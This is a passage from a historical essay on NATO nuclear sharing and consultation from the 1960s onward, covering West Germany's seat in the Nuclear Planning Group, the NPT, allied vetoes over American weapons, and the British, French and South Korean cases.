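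Few allies wanted the fleet badly enough to push for it. Hughes found that no European member apart from Britain, France and West Germany had recently expressed an urgent wish for a voice in nuclear affairs. Italy mostly wanted to belong to any important NATO body. The American veto also limited the fleet's appeal, because members would pay for missiles that only the United States could decide to use. A fleet without a veto would have frightened Moscow and several allies even more, and no American president was likely to agree to it.

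In December 1964 Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies. Belgium and Turkey left the Paris group, which held its last meetings in May 1965.

### A committee of defense ministers

On May 31, 1965, McNamara made the much more modest proposal that four or five defense ministers study how allies could take a larger part in planning for the use of nuclear forces, including the strategic forces based in the United States. The ministers would also look for ways to communicate faster in a crisis, so that governments had time to consult. The proposal offered allies a share in the planning, which officials of the period called "software," rather than a share in the weapons, which they called "hardware."

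McNamara had not described the idea to other NATO governments beforehand. Italy welcomed it the same day as a step toward spreading responsibilities then concentrated in Washington, according to the Wilson Center's *Draft Telegram to Italian Embassies and Permanent Representative to NATO* (1965). Erhard told McNamara a week later that he liked it too, but other West German officials worried that people would see the committee as a substitute for the joint fleet. France saw "no usefulness" in the committee and stayed out.

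McNamara had called the proposed committee a "Select Committee." NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, told him that it would need more members than planned, according to the *Circular Airgram From the Department of State*. By autumn ten countries wanted to take part, and the name had changed to the Special Committee. It could make recommendations but not decisions. Ten ministers were too many for a frank discussion of nuclear secrets, so the committee planned three working groups, on intelligence data, communications and nuclear planning. The planning group mattered most because West Germany would have a voice in it.

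The committee first met in Paris on November 27, 1965. American diplomats had settled nearly everything in advance, but the Dutch minister arrived with orders to get a smaller country into the planning group. Canada, Turkey and Belgium objected to the assumption that this country would be the Netherlands. After some telephone calls to The Hague, the ministers drew lots in private. Turkey won and joined the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy in the group.

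McNamara then told the ministers how many American warheads were in Europe, what types they were, which countries they were in and whose forces they were with. He also gave them the size of the American strategic arsenal. The ministers could use these figures within their own governments. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, the American diplomats heard no skepticism about Washington's intentions. But the West German defense minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, said that no country could depend entirely on others' decisions for its security, and that the committee could not replace a collective nuclear force. Paul Hellyer of Canada asked whether a single ally could veto the use of nuclear weapons, but got no direct answer.

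The committee appealed to governments partly because they could interpret it differently. Both supporters and opponents of more ambitious nuclear sharing saw it as progress, according to a U.S. State Department cable on the NATO ministers' meeting that December.

The planning group's first real discussion took place in Washington in February 1966. The ministers without nuclear weapons wanted assurances that an attack on them would bring a prompt nuclear response, that nobody would start a nuclear war too early, especially from their territory, and that all members would share the risk of devastation as equally as possible. The first reflects a fear of abandonment, and the second a fear of entrapment. American officials then explained how they assessed the Soviet threat and chose their targets. McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous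 five years. Von Hassel repeated that the committee would not be enough for West Germany, though he did not press for a joint force.

The next meeting, in London in late April, covered tactical weapons. The ministers doubted that NATO would gain by using them first in a limited war, because of fallout on allied territory and the risk of escalation. This time von Hassel seemed relaxed about hardware and did not make his usual statement.

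In July the United States proposed making the group permanent. Britain and West Germany asked for more time because they did not want to antagonize France, which had just pulled out of NATO's military command. Britain also wanted to remove joint ownership from the group's agenda. Von Hassel agreed, on the condition that the record left it open for later discussion.

In Rome on September 23, 1966, the ministers recommended a permanent arrangement, which NATO approved on December 14. It consisted of a policy committee open to every member and, beneath it, a Nuclear Planning Group of seven countries to do the detailed work. The first members were the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey, with Greece due to take over Turkey's seat for part of the term.

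The Nuclear Planning Group met in Washington on April 6 and 7, 1967. West Germany's new defense minister, Gerhard Schröder, led a discussion about the role countries hosting nuclear weapons should play in planning for and using them. McNamara reported on American arms talks with the Soviet Union. The communiqué, reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), promised that Washington would keep its allies "fully advised" about those talks, which sounds more like notification than consultation.

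The accounts of these meetings describe much American briefing and several agreements that existing forces were adequate, but they mention no American war plan that changed because an ally objected. This fits Rapp-Hooper's view that consultation mostly carries information from the patron to its allies, although McNamara did learn something from the allies' questions. The clearest sign of allied influence in the first two years was that Britain and West Germany got the United States to wait a few months before making the committee permanent.

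### The intelligence paper of September 1966

Hughes, who directed the State Department's intelligence bureau, sent his paper to the acting secretary of state on September 22, 1966, the day before the Rome meeting. Its subtitle was "Can It Satisfy European Nuclear Aspirations?" He answered that a permanent committee probably could, if it kept up the momentum of its first sixteen months.

Hughes found that West Germany had called for hardware with less and less urgency since the spring of 1965, though its leaders would probably keep asking for a joint force, if only for the record. He gave many reasons for the decline in urgency, most of which had nothing to do with the committee.

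| Reason for weaker German pressure | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| Less fear of war in Europe | Gradually, after the early 1960s |
| Growing interest in détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet bloc | Gradually, after the early 1960s |
| The MLF had shown that most allies were unenthusiastic and France was hostile | By the end of 1964 |
| Britain and others wanted a non-proliferation treaty and thought a German share in the weapons would wreck it | By 1965 |
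| West Germany could voice its concerns in the Special Committee | From November 1965 |
| The allies stopped discussing specific plans for joint ownership | From the end of 1965 |
| France's break with NATO's command preoccupied the alliance | From March 1966 |

The case for including the committee on this list is weaker than it looks. Hughes included it in the summary at the front of the paper but left it out of his longer explanation of the trend in the main text. He wrote there only that German pressure had diminished since the committee was formed, without saying that the committee was the cause.

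The timing does not settle the matter either. Hughes dated the decline from about when McNamara made his proposal, months before the committee met. Yet Alberque records that Bonn sent Washington a new proposal for a joint force on December 20, 1965. Von Hassel was still voicing reservations in February 1966 and had stopped by the end of April. In between, France announced its withdrawal and the United States concluded that hardware would not work. Von Hassel may have stopped because he liked the committee, or because he could see he would not get a fleet.

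Hughes was most optimistic about what the planning group would do for West Germany's status. NATO had just abolished its Standing Group, a military body to which West Germany had never belonged, so the planning group would be the alliance's only "inner circle," and West Germany would be a permanent member. He also expected regular meetings to give Europeans more confidence that the United States would defend them, and perhaps that they would have some say over where and when it used nuclear weapons. Whether they would have that say depended on emergency consultation procedures, which NATO had yet to work out.

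He thought a West German bomb "quite unlikely" in any case. If Bonn broke its 1954 promise, its European allies, the United States and the Soviet Union would all react strongly, and West Germany would end up less secure. In his view, the committee was a response to a demand for a share in a joint force, and Bonn already had other reasons not to build a national force.

The paper gives one bureau's judgment, which the rest of the government had not cleared, and describes West German motives as American analysts saw them. It is useful mainly because Hughes favored the committee and still listed many other causes.

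### The treaty that shaped the offer

While NATO was discussing its committee, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the treaty that became the NPT, and the two sets of talks affected each other. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have barred countries without nuclear weapons from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of such weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, of the White House national security staff, feared that this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. But he also saw a possible deal in which Moscow would drop the wording and Washington would give up the MLF.

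At first Soviet leaders attacked consultation as well. In December 1965 Gromyko complained of attempts to disguise West German access to nuclear weapons by setting up "some sort of committee." In January Johnson replied to a similar complaint that he would not sign anything that kept allies from taking part in their own defense, as long as they did not gain the power to fire nuclear weapons. By June 1966 Dobrynin was telling American officials that the Soviet Union did not mind more consultation in NATO. Moscow's real concern was whether West Germany could ever launch a weapon without American approval.

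On September 22, the day Hughes sent his paper, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Gromyko agreed in New York to draft the treaty's central articles together. On the 24th Gromyko said he was not asking for a ban on consultation. Two days later Erhard told Johnson in Washington that nobody expected hardware any longer. By the end of the month the negotiators had a text that ruled out anything like the MLF but did not restrict the planning group. *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel 2014) treats the planning group's replacement of the MLF as part of how the great powers reached agreement.

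The Non-Proliferation Treaty ruled out the Multilateral Force's shared nuclear fleet, and consultation was the largest role that Moscow would tolerate for West Germany. Bonn was therefore never free to choose between the fleet and a consultative committee on their merits.

The seat also failed to end West Germany's reluctance to give up its nuclear options. American officials wrote *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* on April 21, 1967, two weeks after the planning group's first meeting, as a background paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral. The paper traced Bonn's problems with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to "relinquish for all time" its access to nuclear weapons, at least while the Soviet Union blocked German reunification. It added that Bonn saw little benefit in the treaty but knew it would come under enormous pressure to sign.

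The same paper contains some of the better evidence that a West German voice could change what Washington did. It details West German suggestions that the United States had put into the treaty draft, according to the Wilson Center's *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral)* (1967). However, these suggestions concerned a treaty and came mainly through direct talks between the two governments. In January, for example, American officials answered twelve detailed West German questions about what the draft would allow.

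The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and West Germans argued about it for more than a year. According to *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne 2026), Strauss, by then finance minister, led the opposition because he feared the treaty would leave the country "boxed in." Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, led the supporters. Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969, and West Germany signed on November 28. It ratified the treaty on May 2, 1975.

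West Germany sat in the planning group throughout this argument, so a change of chancellor explains much better than the seat does why it signed in 1969 and not the year before. But the seat may have helped make signing possible. Hughes reported in 1966 that Bonn would apparently accept a treaty if it got the minimum it wanted in security and status. Alberque likewise describes American officials who saw a role for West Germany in nuclear planning as a precondition for any agreement. If they were right, consultation made it easier for West Germany to accept a legal ban, and the ban and its inspections then did much to keep it from building its own weapons.

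### Threats to withdraw protection

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that West Germany pursued a bomb between 1954 and 1969 despite American protection, and that the United States stopped the effort by threatening to abandon West Germany. An ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its patron's promises will last, so guarantees alone will not remove its interest in a bomb. The patron also has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally pursues one, and promise to continue that protection if the ally stops. This works better the more the ally depends on the patron for its defense.

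Few allies depended on a patron as much as West Germany did. It had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, a treaty guarantee and American nuclear weapons that its own forces trained to use. Miller (2016) argues in *Article Review 50* that this makes the case a strong test, because if reassurance were enough to remove an ally's interest in the bomb, it should have done so here. He finds Gerzhoy's evidence convincing.

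Some direct evidence suggests that Kennedy had such a threat in mind. In September 1962 he told the British defense minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if West Germany started a weapons program, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out.'" But this comes from a British record of their conversation, so it does not show what anyone told the West German government.

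An explicit threat may not have been necessary. Hughes thought a West German bomb would transform the country's place in Western defense and leave it less safe, and officials in Bonn could presumably see this for themselves. If an unspoken threat was decisive, it would be hard to find in an archive.

Miller notes that Gerzhoy also names consulting on military strategy, along with stationing troops, as a way for a patron to reassure an ally that gives up the bomb. On this view, the planning group was the reassurance in a bargain that also included a threat.

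Miller also notes that, in Gerzhoy's account, West German confidence in American assurances fell when Johnson gave up on the MLF, and Bonn again became interested in nuclear weapons. Miller concludes that the promise of shared control had been an important part of the reassurance. If so, West Germany at first saw a consultative voice as a poor substitute for co-ownership. Hughes had seen German pressure fading during the same period, but he was describing what Bonn asked its allies for, which may have differed from what its leaders discussed among themselves.

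Besides the threat of abandonment, West Germany was vulnerable to a preventive attack, in which the Soviet Union would strike before West Germany became a stronger military power. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) presents this vulnerability as the main reason America's European allies did not build an independent counterweight to the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. A German bomb would have been an obvious provocation. Help from France was also becoming less likely. As France left NATO's command in 1966, West Germany was working more closely with the United States and Britain, and nuclear questions became taboo between Bonn and Paris, according to Badalassi and Gloriant.

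Alexander Lanoszka, who compared several American allies, puts less weight than Gerzhoy on coercion and more on economic and technological dependence, according to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*.

### What the archives can and cannot separate

West Germany's case does not clearly show whether consultation dissuades allies from building their own weapons. American intelligence found no West German weapons program for consultation to end. Between 1965 and 1967, the plan for a multilateral fleet also collapsed, France left NATO's military command, fear of war receded, and the superpowers agreed on the main terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American troops and warheads stayed in the country throughout, so West Germany never had to rely on consultation alone.

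Scholars disagree about whether West Germany's leaders seriously wanted a bomb. If they did, as Gerzhoy believes, something strong must have stopped them, and a committee with no power of decision is not the most obvious explanation. If they mainly wanted influence and standing, the committee gave them some of both, but there was then little danger of a bomb for it to prevent. American records are not enough to settle the question, because a minister who assured Washington that his country would never build a bomb may have meant it or may have been protecting the alliance on which his country depended. Records of what he told his own colleagues would be better evidence.

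There is more evidence about the fleet. West Germany wanted a share in the weapons, Washington offered consultation instead, and over about a year West Germany stopped insisting on the share. When Erhard met Johnson on September 26, 1966, he said West Germans could do without hardware as long as they knew "which voice they would have in nuclear strategy." But the United States had decided against a joint force in April, so Erhard was offering to give up something he could no longer get.

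## How much say NATO allies have over nuclear use

NATO never gave Erhard a clear answer about how much say West Germany would have when a US president was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. From 1962 the allies had a general promise of consultation, and a few had agreements with Washington that seemed to give them a veto. Most of these promises had exceptions, and only some allies had any physical means of enforcing them.

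### The Athens Guidelines

In its first years NATO had no agreed way of deciding to use nuclear weapons. In March 1954 Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation." A month later the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the allies that Washington would consult them, except when consulting would endanger them. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, uses declassified records to trace the allies' attempts over the next three decades to get a firmer commitment.

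NATO ministers agreed on the first guidelines in Athens in May 1962. These distinguished three situations.

| Soviet action | What the allies could expect |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack on NATO | "Extremely limited" possibilities for consultation |
| A large conventional attack | Consultation "anticipated" |
| A smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold | "Prior consultation" in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body |

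The promise to consult allies was firmest for the least urgent case, and even then it applied only if time and circumstances permitted. The public knew even less, because the ministers' communiqué, which NATO later reprinted, mentioned exchanging information about the role of nuclear weapons but not a right to be consulted before their use.

The guidelines also left out the procedure. Nobody had settled whether the council would vote, whether one member could block a decision, or who would tell the commander. A Pentagon analysis that July called the process "obscure." General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought the council would make the final decision once the president had released the weapons. During a 1966 exercise, his successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, was asked what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons and said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

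This vagueness suited Washington. In 1968 Brosio, the secretary general, asked governments in a questionnaire who would make the decision and whether the allies should try to reach a common view. The United States deliberately did not reply. The others agreed that they should be able to give their views on any proposed use, and that the nuclear power would then decide.

Britain and Canada suggested going further by giving the allies a veto after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that the Soviet Union might then paralyze NATO by cutting off a single committee. They also wanted to be free to discuss a request that a commander was considering without telling the other allies about it. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US ambassador to NATO, told the allies that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view. A 1985 US Senate report concluded that the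 "time and circumstances" clause made consultation optional.

NATO practiced consulting its members about nuclear use. In a 1975 exercise, commanders sent requests to use nuclear weapons to a committee of the allies, and the secretary general passed the committee's views on to the nuclear powers. The messages traveled so slowly that commanders had to send a warning before each request. The West German ambassador complained that other governments had not sent senior people. At an earlier exercise, one participant noticed staff officers trying to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve. In a real war, allies would have depended on such messages for much of their information.

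In 1973 the United States signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to consult urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. It had discussed the text with Britain but not with all its other allies. Some allies concluded that Moscow now had a better claim to be consulted than they did.

### Special weight and separate deals

In April 1967, the month the planning group first met, West Germany asked NATO to give host countries a "special influence" on nuclear decisions. A year later, the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the countries most directly affected. These included any country where NATO would use the weapons or from which it would launch them, and any country that supplied the aircraft or missiles to deliver them. The rule also gave special weight to the country that supplied the warheads, which was usually the United States.

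Special weight did not give an ally a veto. Before the end of 1960, Norway had asked for a veto over any use of allied nuclear weapons on its territory, but Norstad offered only to get its approval in advance "to the maximum practicable extent."

Some allies did better by negotiating directly with Washington. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Michaels and Majnemer, 2025) describes the terms four of them obtained.

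| Ally | What the United States promised | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1958 and later | The president and prime minister would decide together, speaking personally, before American weapons were used from Britain | Covered only forces in Britain and British waters |
| Italy, 1962 | Both governments had to agree before any use of the American weapons in Italy | Only one type of missile needed an Italian key, and it left in 1963 |
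| Canada, 1963 | Both governments had to authorize use, with consultation beforehand "where practical" | A 1965 agreement let the commander bypass Canada in an emergency |
| West Germany, 1968 | Consultation | No joint authorization |

On paper, Italy had one of the strongest agreements. American officials first offered vague wording about NATO procedures but gave way when the Italians held out. But Italy had a physical key only for its Jupiter missiles. After the United States removed them, Italy had to trust the Americans to keep their word about the other weapons on Italian soil.

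Canada's agreement looked almost as strong. Before he became prime minister in 1963, Pearson assured Canadians that an American finger would be on the trigger but a Canadian one on the safety catch. Canada's military objected that the weapons were for shooting down Soviet bombers, and that there would be no time to consult anyone once the bombers were overhead. Pearson insisted on joint authorization anyway. Two years later the governments agreed that the commander of North American air defense could use the weapons without Canada's authorization in certain emergencies. These included a Soviet attack on North America, which was the situation Canada had accepted the weapons for.

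In 1967, West Germany asked for immediate notice of any request to use selected weapons on or from its soil, joint consultation before their release, and the right to confirm any such use by its own forces. According to the U.S. State Department, the consultation arrangements that President Johnson approved in March 1968 were meant to satisfy German requests for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field." Yet in 1972, after more than five years in the planning group, West Germany was seeking further assurances from President Nixon, so its seat had evidently not removed its worries about what would happen in a war.

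Yet West German officials had reasons not to press for a veto, even though theirs was, according to AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020), the only NATO country certain to be destroyed by its own allies' nuclear weapons. They feared that a slow decision would let the fighting spread into the German interior and cause greater destruction there. They also thought that the Soviet Union would be less afraid of a nuclear response if several countries could block it.

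Bonn made a similar arrangement with Britain in 1971. Before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in West Germany, the prime minister had to consult the chancellor but did not need his agreement. France had short-range missiles from 1974 that would probably have landed on West German territory, but it did not promise to consult Bonn about them until 1986. When the Cold War ended, it was still unclear how France would have kept that promise. The difference may be partly because Britain was using German soil, while France was not asking Bonn for anything comparable. French leaders also disliked any limit on their freedom to decide.

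### What an ally could physically stop

In a 2022 factsheet quoted by Majnemer, NATO made the much stronger statement that a nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorization from the US president and the British prime minister. Because the group works by consensus, this seems to give every NATO member except France a veto. During the Cold War, the group dealt with peacetime policy and had no substantive role in a wartime decision.

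However, the statement covers only NATO missions, and a president might order a strike without calling it a NATO mission. NATO's policy page, updated in May 2026, does not repeat the sentence about explicit approval. It describes the planning group as the forum for "consultation and decision-making" in peacetime, crisis and conflict, and says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe.

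Majnemer concludes that allies without American nuclear bombs on their soil have few practical ways to stop a president who decides to strike without their agreement. The United States keeps about 100 of these bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, with coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. Six other allies supply conventional aircraft to support a nuclear mission, for example by refueling the bombers or attacking air defenses. They are the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Poland and two countries that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) could not identify. These six could withhold their aircraft, but the United States could use its own instead.

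Host countries have more say, though how much depends on who flies the aircraft. Italy has two bases with American nuclear bombs. At Ghedi, Italian pilots would deliver an estimated 10 to 15 of them, and the Italian government could veto their use by ordering the pilots not to fly. At Aviano, American pilots would deliver another 20 to 30. To stop them, Italy would have to close its airspace or obstruct American forces on the ground, and nobody knows whether it would.

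Turkey is somewhere in between. American aircraft would deliver the 20 to 30 bombs at Incirlik, but Turkey does not let the United States station those aircraft there permanently, so they would have to fly in first. Even at Ghedi, Italy's veto is incomplete, because the United States could keep the bombs from the Italians and send its own aircraft to collect them.

Physical possession could also give allies more control than Washington had intended. In 1960, a group of American congressmen inspected nuclear sites in Europe and were shocked. They warned in their report that the United States lost possession of its warheads once the warheads were "mated with Allied missiles," according to *NATO's Role in Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Nuti, 2021). The Pentagon replied that it had to accept less than assured control in Europe. These allies had gained influence without any new right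 to be consulted.

When the United States brought cruise missiles to Britain in the 1980s, British ministers considered asking for a second key. They decided against it, partly because it would suggest they had lost confidence in the Americans. But crews were supposed to drive the missiles off their bases before firing them, which required help from the host country. The 1985 Senate report said this gave hosts "an effective potential veto," although the crews could technically fire from inside the base.

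In these cases, allies got their leverage mainly from what they supplied, such as bases, airspace, aircraft and pilots, and much less from a seat on a committee. Italy and Canada won joint authorization while the United States was negotiating to keep weapons on their territory and needed their consent. Dutch chipmaking machines are a similar source of leverage in AI.

Allies that supplied something useful did not always get a veto, as West Germany's weaker agreement shows. A veto may also protect a host from entrapment, but not from abandonment.

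### Credibility against consensus

Giving allies a real veto makes it less likely that NATO will use nuclear weapons when an ally needs it to. Suppose each of the 14 members that took part in nuclear planning after France left had a 95 percent chance of approving a strike, and each decided independently. The chance that all 14 would approve would be about 49 percent. With the 31 members of today's planning group, it would be about 20 percent. Governments facing the same attack would not decide independently, so these figures are too low, but each added veto still gives an adversary another government to frighten or persuade.

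A weaker threat might still be enough to deter Moscow. Denis Healey, the British defense secretary in the late 1960s, joked that it took 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians and 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Lutsch thinks this exaggerates the gap and makes allies look naive (*The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO*, 2016). But if Healey was even partly right, a veto would damage the allies' confidence more than it would damage deterrence.

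If a host country can't enforce its veto over American nuclear weapons in practice, it bears the risks of a nuclear strike without controlling whether the weapons are used. An adversary may bomb an air base because the weapons are there, even if the host never approved their use.

Allies also disagree about whether escalation or weak deterrence is the greater danger. The countries that host US nuclear weapons today are far from Russia's border, and Majnemer expects them to worry more about escalation. Polls after Russia's invasion of Ukraine found that most Germans and Dutch people still opposed using nuclear weapons, even in response to a Russian nuclear attack. Poland and the Baltic states are more exposed and may care more that NATO's nuclear threat is believable, so a rule that reassured Germany could alarm Poland.

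NATO mostly coped with this during the Cold War by not spelling out who would decide. Majnemer argues that this ambiguity works only while allies trust the United States to protect their interests and keep its agreements, and that Trump has given them reason to doubt both. Trump has threatened the sovereignty of Canada and of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. An ally threatened in this way may wonder whether the United States would keep a promise to consult it if the two disagreed.

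### Shaping the rules beforehand

Consultation can still matter if it takes place long before a crisis. A president with only hours to decide would choose among existing plans, and allies might have helped write the rules behind them. The best-documented example is NATO's Provisional Political Guidelines of 1969, which covered the first use of tactical nuclear weapons.

The United States and its European allies disagreed about what tactical nuclear weapons were for. To the Europeans these weapons were strategic, because they would explode on European land. Secretary of State William Rogers explained the disagreement to Nixon in a January 1969 memorandum, *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*. According to Rogers, the Europeans wanted to threaten early nuclear use to deter a Soviet attack, while the Americans were more concerned with limiting the damage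 if one came.

European members of the planning group wanted guidelines soon, while the United States urged careful study first. In October 1968, after two years of studies, the group asked Britain and West Germany to draft them, and the two countries began in November. By January they still disagreed about whether to discuss giving commanders authority in advance and whether to limit the size of explosions according to location. The United States asked them to stay in touch but had not yet seen a draft.

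The guidelines NATO adopted later that year treated first use mainly as a way to signal resolve, according to Michaels. This seems closer to the European position Rogers had described than to the American one. *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of 'flexible response'* also finds that Britain and West Germany were influential in developing the guidance. West Germany had therefore helped write the doctrine for using American nuclear weapons, although it had none of its own.

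Healey thought this kind of work made dependence tolerable. He told the planning group in 1969 that historians might wonder why countries on the front line left vital decisions to those furthest from the fighting. He answered that they would continue to do so if they had thought the problem through in peacetime and agreed in principle on what to do. Lutsch considers the guidelines a core part of West German confidence in American protection. This is some of the strongest support for the idea that consultation can dissuade allies from building their own weapons, although Healey spoke for a country that already had the bomb.

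The German role did not reassure everyone in Britain. That May, the Labour MP Frank Allaun questioned Healey about it, according to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates. Allaun suggested that Healey might believe the work gave NATO more control over future German nuclear activity, but that Bonn might support it for the opposite reason.

The allies did not always get their way. Some wanted commanders to have advance authority over atomic demolition munitions, small nuclear charges for blocking an invader's route, but the United States refused. Consultation instead changed West Germany's view. It became less keen on these weapons after studying how much of its own territory they would destroy. The 1969 guidelines were instructions for NATO's military planners and left the final decision to the nuclear powers.

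Ten years later, Britain and West Germany pushed a reluctant United States to put new medium-range missiles in Europe. Lutsch gives this as an example of allies demanding more nuclear protection than Washington thought necessary. The allies also used their influence to reduce the danger of abandonment, by getting the United States to commit itself more visibly. However, their influence came from more than a committee, since the missiles had to be based on allied territory.

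Kamp (2025), in a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, observes that NATO had an agreed nuclear strategy during the Cold War but has largely ignored the subject in recent debates. Open questions include which targets would be eligible and how allies would approve a strike.

In a statement on June 18, 2026, the planning group's ministers agreed to modernize NATO's nuclear forces and strengthen its planning capacity (NATO, 2026). It was their first such statement since 2007, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. The ministers promised to share the "responsibilities, risks, and burdens" of collective defense, but did not explain what part allies would have in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

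## What case studies and statistics say about allied nuclear restraint

Among Britain, France and South Korea, the allies with more say in American decisions did not show more restraint in pursuing nuclear weapons. In the 1940s Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, at least on paper, and built its own anyway. France asked for a similar right in 1958, failed to get it and tested a bomb in 1960. South Korea met yearly with American defense officials from 1968, but it began a weapons program a few years later and then gave it up under American pressure.

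### Britain built while it had a veto

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They also promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. British officials gave that consent in July 1945, a month before the attack on Hiroshima.

The partnership broke down after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off all other countries, including Britain. Americans who shared information about the bomb risked death or life imprisonment. Britain would have preferred to keep working with the United States, as Lanoszka (2018) writes in *Atomic Assurance*, a study of why American allies did or did not seek nuclear weapons. In January 1947 a small group of ministers under Prime Minister Clement Attlee decided to build a British bomb. Britain still had its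 veto then, but gave it up a year later in return for some technical cooperation. It tested its first bomb in 1952.

Britain built its own bomb despite having a veto, a much stronger right than West Germany later got in the Nuclear Planning Group. This seems to count against the idea that a voice dissuades allies. But by 1947 the British may not have thought their veto was worth much, because it came from a secret wartime agreement that most members of Congress had never heard of. Britain had also just lost its share in the research, so it had little reason to think a US president would ask its permission in an emergency.

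Britain also had motives that no American promise could have removed. It had faced Germany alone in 1940 and wanted a weapon that would deter anyone from bombing it again. It wanted to remain a great power too, and the chief scientist of its program said the test of a first-class power was whether it had made an atomic bomb. Lanoszka thinks fear of American abandonment added to these motives, but Britain's interest in a bomb began before the alliance.

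Britain's bomb later helped persuade the United States to consult it. President Eisenhower was more willing to share nuclear technology with Britain than with other allies, partly because Britain was already a nuclear power and so posed less of a proliferation risk. The Thor missiles and the 1958 promise of joint decisions both came after the first British test. Other allies could reasonably have concluded that building a bomb was a way to be consulted.

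American technology did more than consultation to make the British force less independent. Britain's own missile projects went badly, so Prime Minister Harold Macmillan arranged to buy an American missile, Skybolt, and the defense establishment came to rely entirely on it. The Kennedy administration then told Britain that it might cancel Skybolt. After a bitter quarrel, Britain got Polaris submarine missiles instead, gave the United States the use of a submarine base in Scotland and agreed to consider joining the Multilateral Force. Access to better missiles had persuaded Britain to stop making its own, and it still uses American ones, though it kept its own warheads and submarines.

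### France asked for a voice after it had started

Working groups on nuclear weapons formed inside the French government at the end of 1954, and France set up a test center in the Algerian desert in 1957. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June.

On September 17, de Gaulle sent Eisenhower and Macmillan a memorandum proposing that the United States, Britain and France together make the main decisions about world security, including the use of nuclear weapons. This would have given France something close to a veto. Eisenhower turned it down but agreed to some lower-level talks among the three governments. In February 1960 France exploded a device about four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, roughly on the schedule Gaillard had set.

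Eisenhower's refusal therefore cannot explain why France began its nuclear program. It might explain why de Gaulle did not slow the program down, but there were other reasons. French leaders had hoped for American nuclear strikes in Indochina in 1954 and did not get them. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether later presidents would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free, and a seat on a three-power directorate would not have assured him that they would.

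Some French officials wanted more influence, but they expected to get it from the bomb. The chief of the French general staff believed that only countries with their own nuclear weapons would keep some autonomy and have real influence on the allies' common defense plans. On this view, a consultative seat without a bomb would have given France little influence, so the offer of a seat would have been a poor reason to give up its nuclear program.

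In Lanoszka's comparison, Washington also had less leverage over France than over Britain. Britain had a weak economy, and its nuclear force needed American technology. France's economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and by 1965 France was converting its surplus dollars into gold and putting pressure on the American currency. France kept full control of its nuclear weapons, and by the end of the 1960s the United States was seeking its cooperation on them.

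### South Korea heard about the troops too late

South Korea is the closest case to a test of consultation, because it had a regular channel to Washington before it started a nuclear weapons program. In January 1968, North Korean commandos tried to assassinate President Park Chung-hee at his residence. Park asked an American envoy, Cyrus Vance, to promise that the United States would respond automatically to another such raid. Vance refused, but the two countries' defense ministers held the first of their annual meetings that year.

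The meetings gave Park no say in whether American troops would leave South Korea, the decision that mattered most to him. South Korea had about fifty thousand soldiers fighting in Vietnam, and its leaders believed that this would keep American troops in Korea at least until the war ended. In San Francisco in August 1969, President Nixon told Park that the United States would not reduce its commitments, but he did not directly answer Park's question about troop withdrawals. According to a historian whom Lanoszka quotes, Park left believing that any withdrawal would come only after full consultation.

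Within a few months Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that it was time to cut the American force in Korea by half. In March 1970 he ordered one of the two divisions there to leave by the middle of 1971, which would reduce the number of troops from 61,000 to 40,000. Park called the news a "profound shock" and asked for a five-year delay. American officials met the South Koreans repeatedly over the following months, but only to discuss compensation and timing. In November, Secretary of State William Rogers observed that Park had probably realized Washington would not reconsider.

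In August 1970 South Korea set up two agencies to look into making nuclear weapons, and in 1972 it began a secret program called Project 890. It hired a French company to design a plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, signed a contract with a Belgian company for fuel fabrication facilities, and sought a Canadian reactor well suited to making plutonium for weapons. But Lanoszka describes the program as still largely aspirational in 1974.

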